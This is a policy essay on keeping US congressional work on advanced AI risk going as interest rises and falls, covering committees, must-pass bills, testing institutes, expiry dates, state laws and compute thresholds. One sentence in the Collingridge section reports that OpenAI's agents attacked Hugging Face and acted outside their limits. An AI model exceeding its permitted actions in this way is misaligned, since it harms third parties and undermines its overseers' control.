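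Voters were also less divided than their leaders. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 79 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. The parties differed more over whether to trust the government to regulate AI. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats had at least some confidence in the United States to regulate it effectively, probably because a Republican was president. Jacobson et al. also cite research that found growing party differences over AI governance. All these figures predate the "hoax" posts, and voters often adopt the view of a leader they support, so the gap may since have widened.

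### Whether party conflict ends attention

House members kept working on much the same driverless car bill after the unanimity of 2017 was gone, so party conflict did not make Congress forget the subject. On AI, conflict gives Democrats a reason to keep raising the subject. They campaigned on it in 2026, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing. Lieu has privately proposed that a Democratic-controlled House create a bipartisan select committee on AI, a temporary panel devoted to that one subject.

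Such a committee can end when the House changes hands, as two on climate change did. Democrats created the first in 2007, and Republicans abolished it in 2011. Democrats set up another in 2019, and it ended when Republicans regained the House in 2023. Attention to climate change lasted for decades, but the amount depended on which party ran the chamber. The main climate law passed in 2022 with no Republican votes, through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Three years later Republicans cut back many of its tax credits in the budget act from which the Senate had struck the ban on state AI laws.

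That procedure is of little use for AI safety because it covers only budgetary matters. A duty to audit frontier models would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has called the danger a hoax. A state controlled by one party doesn't face these obstacles, and Colorado's party-line insurance bill became law. Party conflict in Washington is therefore likely to produce more hearings on AI from January but fewer federal laws, unless enough Republicans vote against Trump's position. Tillis, one of the few senators to openly dispute the word "hoax", is retiring.

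## Ways to keep policy on advanced AI risk when interest swings

Congress will probably hold more hearings on AI starting in January, but they could drop off just as quickly once the news moves on or the House changes hands again. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk want arrangements that would keep policy work going through a lull. Others think legislators have often been right to lose interest in a subject.

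### Whether policy should follow demonstrated harm

One reason to protect policy on advanced AI from swings in interest is that interest tracks danger poorly. Official interest in AI safety fell in early 2025 because of a change of president, a new Chinese competitor and a scramble for investment, none of which made the models safer. Preparation also takes years. A government can't recruit people who know how to test a model for biological misuse, or negotiate access to unreleased models, in the week after an incident. Companies lobby in quiet years as well as busy ones, so if public pressure comes only in bursts, legislators hear mostly from industry in between. If the first clear demonstration of harm is irreversible, there will be no chance to learn from it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made a shorter version of this argument after the September 2026 warnings. He says in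 *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his Senate office, that Congress can act without first settling experts' disagreements about timelines or probabilities.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-known case on the other side in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. If AI spreads at a similar pace, governments will see harms while they are still small, in time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on risks, collect reports of failures and strengthen defences such as cybersecurity, all of which would help whether or not the worst fears are right. They object to restricting who may build powerful models because they think it would concentrate the technology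 in a few companies and leave society more fragile if AI turns out to be an ordinary, if important, invention.

There is also a democratic objection to protecting programmes from lapses in public interest, because doing so largely shields them from public judgement. Legislators lose interest in many subjects, as they did in grey goo, because the fears were exaggerated.

Advocates of industry self-regulation add that companies understand their own systems and can change a safeguard in days, while passing a statute takes years. In late September 2026, President Trump said that leading technology companies had signed an accord to police themselves, and Speaker Mike Johnson offered "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Such accords are weak because outsiders can't easily check whether companies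 comply, and a company that believes its rivals are cheating has a strong reason to stop complying.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma in 1980. A society can easily change a technology when it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. The two sides mostly disagree about how AI's harms will arrive. Waiting for evidence is reasonable if they come as a series of limited incidents, but could be disastrous if the first serious one is very large. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was visible and limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the agents also acted outside their limits, as the other side had predicted.

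Both sides can accept protecting a government's ability to notice and understand harm. They disagree about protecting limits imposed on developers before harm occurs, so a method that keeps testers and reports in place is easier to defend than one that locks in restrictions.

### Bills ready before the window opens

Kingdon's policy windows close quickly, and legislators tend to use whatever text already exists. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal regulator for consumer loans in a 2007 article, before the financial crisis. Congress created one in 2010. Members seem unlikely to have designed such an agency from scratch during a banking collapse.

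September 2026 partly tested whether having a bill ready helps AI legislation. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was ready, while another group of senators was still negotiating. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that it was unclear whether this group could even introduce a bill before the election. The finished bill did no better, because the leadership would not schedule it. A finished bill lets legislators act when an opportunity arises, but it can't force a majority leader to give it floor time.

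It is better to draft a bill on advanced AI risk before a crisis, because lobbyists and exhausted staff will otherwise write one in a fortnight when the crisis comes. A bill that has been public for a year has at least had critics. Obernolte and Trahan changed their revenue test and narrowed their preemption clause within seven weeks of publishing a draft, which they could not have done in the middle of an emergency. The usual objection is that laws passed in a panic are bad laws, and that people with a draft ready will present it as the answer to whatever has just happened. The Patriot Act supports this objection, since many of its provisions were things their supporters already wanted.

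Legislators may prepare better for the next surge of interest in AI by working on questions that no single draft bill can settle. Three bipartisan plans each give power over frontier models to a different department, and their sponsors disagree about state laws. If the sponsors haven't agreed on these points when interest returns, they will spend that time arguing about them.

### Chip controls and the defense bill

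Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill avoids the need for separate floor time. The best recent example is a set of limits on selling AI chips to China. In July 2026, legislators moved the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The main one would stop Nvidia and other American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Blackwell chips are a generation ahead of the H200 chips that the US government allows into China case by case.

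The companies had five months to get the measures out again. By the end of September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them (Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). In November Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that legislators could protect American technology without harming the chip industry. (The NDAA is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill.)

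Then, in November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unexpectedly resigned after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might now have to bargain over the measures. On 3 December, the day Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for them for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed, and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The final text of the bill was still to come.

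The scandal helped a measure that was already in the bill. If it had broken in a year when the chip bills were still in committee, members would have had to find floor time before the Christmas recess, and the companies would only have had to wait. The two methods therefore work best together, with finished text placed early in a must-pass bill.

The chip measures are an imperfect precedent for frontier safety. Rivalry with China won support for them, but it is also the most common argument against restricting American developers. Keeping chips from Chinese companies may slow the spread of dangerous models, but it does nothing about those built in the United States. The route they took also gives a few people a veto. Scott could have stopped the measures without a public vote by withholding his agreement.

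Opponents of attaching AI measures to larger bills say this lets Congress make important policy in thousands of pages that members dare not reject. The complaint is fair, and supporters of AI safety laws made it when the White House tried to put a ban on state AI laws into the defense bill in 2025. The best answer is to require hearings and a committee vote before anyone attaches a measure. Some of the frontier bills would eventually meet this condition, but none does yet.

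### Institutes that test AI models

A permanent body keeps working when legislators turn to other issues. The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model because it investigates plane crashes whether or not they are in the news. It is not a regulator, so it can criticise regulators, and Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. It published a full account of the Tempe crash twenty months after Elaine Herzberg's death.

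The American testing centre for AI has no such legal footing. In 2024 Maria Cantwell and Todd Young sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, into law. More than 45 organisations, including leading technology companies, urged Congress to pass it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The committee approved the bill, but it never reached the president. Cantwell later said that it and other AI bills "kind of got stuck in the lame duck", the session between an election and the new Congress (IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*). This left the next administration free to change the institute's name and mission without going to Congress.

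Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute either, but has done better. The government started it with £100 million and, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, exempted it from civil service pay limits so that it could hire experts. It survived the change of government in 2024 and was renamed in 2025. Money and good staff may protect an institute more than a founding law does, at least in a country where the parties agree that it is useful.

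A statute would mainly settle what the body must do. An institute that needs developers' permission to test their models, as the British one does, has an incentive to soften its findings, and a legal right of access would reduce that incentive. Industry support for the 2024 bill is therefore encouraging but also slightly worrying, because companies rarely lobby for an inspector they expect to be strict, and a voluntary tester can be a cheap way to reassure customers.

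### Reports, reviews and expiry dates

A deadline can bring a subject back to a committee on a set date, regardless of news coverage or lobbying. American surveillance law is an example. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. A bill to end the practice won 58 votes in the Senate in November 2014, two short of what it needed. The part of the Patriot Act that the agency relied on was due to expire in June 2015, and Congress passed a similar bill that month, even though public anger had cooled. The agency's supporters could no longer block reform and keep the law as it was, because without a new bill they would lose powers they wanted to keep.

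An expiry date favours whoever prefers what happens when the law lapses. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and opponents had only to do nothing for the ban to end in 2004. A frontier AI law with an end date would face the same risk. Legislators should therefore put the end date on the part of the law that a well-funded group wants to keep. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done this by limiting preemption to three years. AI companies would have had to ask Congress for an extension, and safety advocates could have asked for something in return. If the FRONTIER Act instead makes preemption permanent while the duties on companies need regular renewal, the industry will hold the stronger position at every renewal.

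The chip measures work the other way. Nvidia gains if the 18-month ban lapses, so the ban's supporters will have to persuade legislators again, perhaps in a year with no scandal.

Reporting duties are weaker than expiry dates because legislators can ignore a report. The nanotechnology initiative has published yearly reports for two decades without rekindling much interest in Congress. A law can make reports harder to ignore by also requiring a hearing. Since 1978 the Federal Reserve has had to report to Congress on monetary policy twice a year, and its chair testifies before a committee in each chamber. Members use much of the time for speeches, but the hearings give them a regular chance to ask about interest rates even in dull years. A similar twice-yearly hearing with the head of the AI testing centre would cost little. Narayanan and Kapoor could presumably support it, since it commits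 Congress to looking at the evidence without deciding in advance what it will show.

### State laws as insurance

State legislatures rarely lose interest all at once, since different parties control them and they meet on different calendars. A law in one large state may be enough to spread a policy nationally. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked, and other states copied it until Alabama became the last to do so in 2018. Congress never passed a general law on the subject, but most national companies now notify customers in every state.

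This would suit frontier AI, since a California law already covers most of the companies that build the models. Legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's count, so proposals won't run out soon. Companies also keep bringing the subject back to Congress by pressing for relief from state rules.

The objection to state AI laws is that one state's voters should not set national security policy for the country, and state officials cannot easily see the classified information needed to judge, say, a biological threat. That is a good argument for federal testing, but a weaker one for overriding state rules on safety plans and incident reports, which need no classified information, before Congress has replaced them with anything as strong.

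### A committee for AI

On 29 September 2026 Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI, arguing that Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep up with the technology (Keith (2026), *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Gallego called for a similar body with subpoena power, leaders from both parties and a duty to recommend legislation.

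After the midterms, the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was challenging Chuck Schumer, and on 19 November John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked both men for a plan to regulate AI from their first day. In a letter released by his Senate office (2026), Hickenlooper suggested a select committee with enough power and resources to complement the existing ones and keep a "constant spotlight on AI". He added that this would position Democrats as the party Americans trusted on AI, an awkward argument for a committee meant to survive changes of party control.

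Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of members from both chambers and also wanted existing committees to do more oversight, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also wanted to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies could not stall bills indefinitely, as Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*. Schumer's spokesperson replied that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

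Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December (MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026)). Van Hollen got 12 votes, according to Lee's *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (2026). Senators mostly argued about the party's strategy and whether it needed a new face, so the result was not a vote against an AI committee. But Schumer's approach gives the leading role to committee chairs, who have the most to lose from a new panel.

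Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, is the clearest example. About 37 per cent of the Senate's AI bills in this Congress went to his committee, compared with 16 and 9 per cent for the next two, according to Lawfare. The objection from his position is that the Senate already has a committee that handles most technology bills, and another would add a second set of hearings and one more chair whose agreement a bill needs. Cruz accepts new bodies that only advise. He and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced a bill for a commission within the legislative branch on the ethics of emerging technologies, with no regulatory power (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Warnock Introduce Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act*). Cantwell, who is in line to succeed him, would have the same reason to guard the committee's bills.

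The same figures also support the opposing argument. If the busiest committee handles 37 per cent of the bills, nearly two-thirds go elsewhere, and no group of senators is responsible for the whole subject. Loss of control is especially likely to be overlooked when committees see AI as a matter of commerce, energy or defence.

Precedents suggest that a committee's design matters a great deal. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee can't send bills to the floor, but its two leaders, one from each party, wrote the 2024 bill that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and the bill became law as part of a foreign-aid package. The committee has outlasted the Congress that created it, and its members were among those who interviewed Huang on 1 December. Both parties wanted it, unlike the two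 House committees on climate change.

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 and let it write legislation for both chambers. For three decades its members knew more about nuclear technology than anyone else in Congress, but they also came to protect the industry. The committee was at the centre of what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. Congress abolished it in 1977, after critics had complained for years that it promoted reactors and neglected their dangers. A permanent AI committee would attract members with AI companies in their states, and they might well protect that industry too.

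A select committee modeled on the China committee seems like the better option. It would have subpoena power and staff, but other committees would keep their bills, so no single group could shut the rest out. It may be hard to create, because ending Senate debate on the resolution would take 60 votes. Hickenlooper estimated that Democrats would likely hold no more than 56 seats, so they might need at least four Republicans.

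Congress should be busy with tech investigations in 2027. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track what members have promised to investigate once Democrats gain the power to subpoena on 3 January. The subjects include AI companies, Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Most have a clearer villain than catastrophic risk does, so a new majority with a presidential election two years away will find them hard to resist.

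### How Congress lost its technology experts

Van Hollen also proposed bringing back the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to give its committees independent advice. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years, according to Transformer. Committee leaders asked for the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. This seems a good design for keeping expert advice out of party politics.

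The founding statute of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) protected it from presidents but not from the appropriations committees in Congress. In 1994, Republicans won both chambers for the first time in forty years, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, wanted a smaller government. Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995 through one of the yearly spending bills that were supposed to sustain it. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists on paper.

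The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost $22 million a year at the end, about $45 million in today's money. Cutting it saved almost nothing, but few people outside Washington noticed. The nanotechnology programme pays for laboratories in many states, whose universities would complain if it were cut. An AI testing centre with a few hundred staff near Washington looks more like the OTA, and its most likely defenders are the companies it tests. Spreading some of its work among university laboratories would be less efficient, but would give more members of Congress a reason to defend it.

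Other institutions have partly filled the gap. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer the team was "better than nothing". Germany kept its parliamentary office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Meta and Google spent $42.5 million on American lobbying in 2025, about as much as the OTA's last budget in today's money.

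### Rules that go out of date

Methods that keep a policy in place when interest fades also keep its mistakes in place. In 1986 Congress let the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, and people who left messages on a server for six months had probably abandoned them. Within twenty years, keeping old email was normal. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require a warrant, but the Senate never took up the bill. Hardly anyone defended the old rule on its merits, but because a law already covered the subject, changing it was nobody's priority.

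Training-compute thresholds are going the same way much faster. President Biden's order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, on the reasoning that a model below it was unlikely to be much more dangerous than those already on sale. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If the requirement halves every h months, then after t months a developer can match a model that once needed C₀ operations with

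C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h).

Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At eight months per halving, the requirement falls by a factor of about 27 over the 38 months from October 2023 to December 2026, from 10²⁶ operations to 3.7 × 10²⁴. A model as capable as those Biden's order was meant to catch would then be well under the American threshold and also under the EU's, which is 10²⁵. At fourteen months per halving, it would need 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations and would still be covered in Europe, though not in the United States.

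The calculation assumes that a past trend continued, which it may not have, but later developments are consistent with the result. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the Chinese company's breakthrough in January 2025, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation. Trump revoked the order after fifteen months, but California's law and the FRONTIER Act use its threshold.

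The threshold was only ever a simple first filter, and the companies most likely to build something dangerous still exceed it by a wide margin. A rule that covers the biggest developers is worth having, but this one becomes less useful as companies below the threshold produce more capable models. Congress's record with email suggests that members will not get round to changing it.

Legislators can avoid the problem by fixing the duty in the statute and letting another body set the threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold and also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California was more cautious. From January 2027 a state agency must review the law's definitions every year and advise the legislature whether to update them, but legislators still have to act. The EU's method is quicker, but officials who can tighten a threshold can also loosen it when companies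 complain, with much less publicity than a vote.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. An agency that stretched an old definition to cover a new kind of model would now be more likely to lose in court. Congress would have to state explicitly that the agency may change the threshold and what the threshold is for, so that a judge could tell whether a new number still served that purpose.
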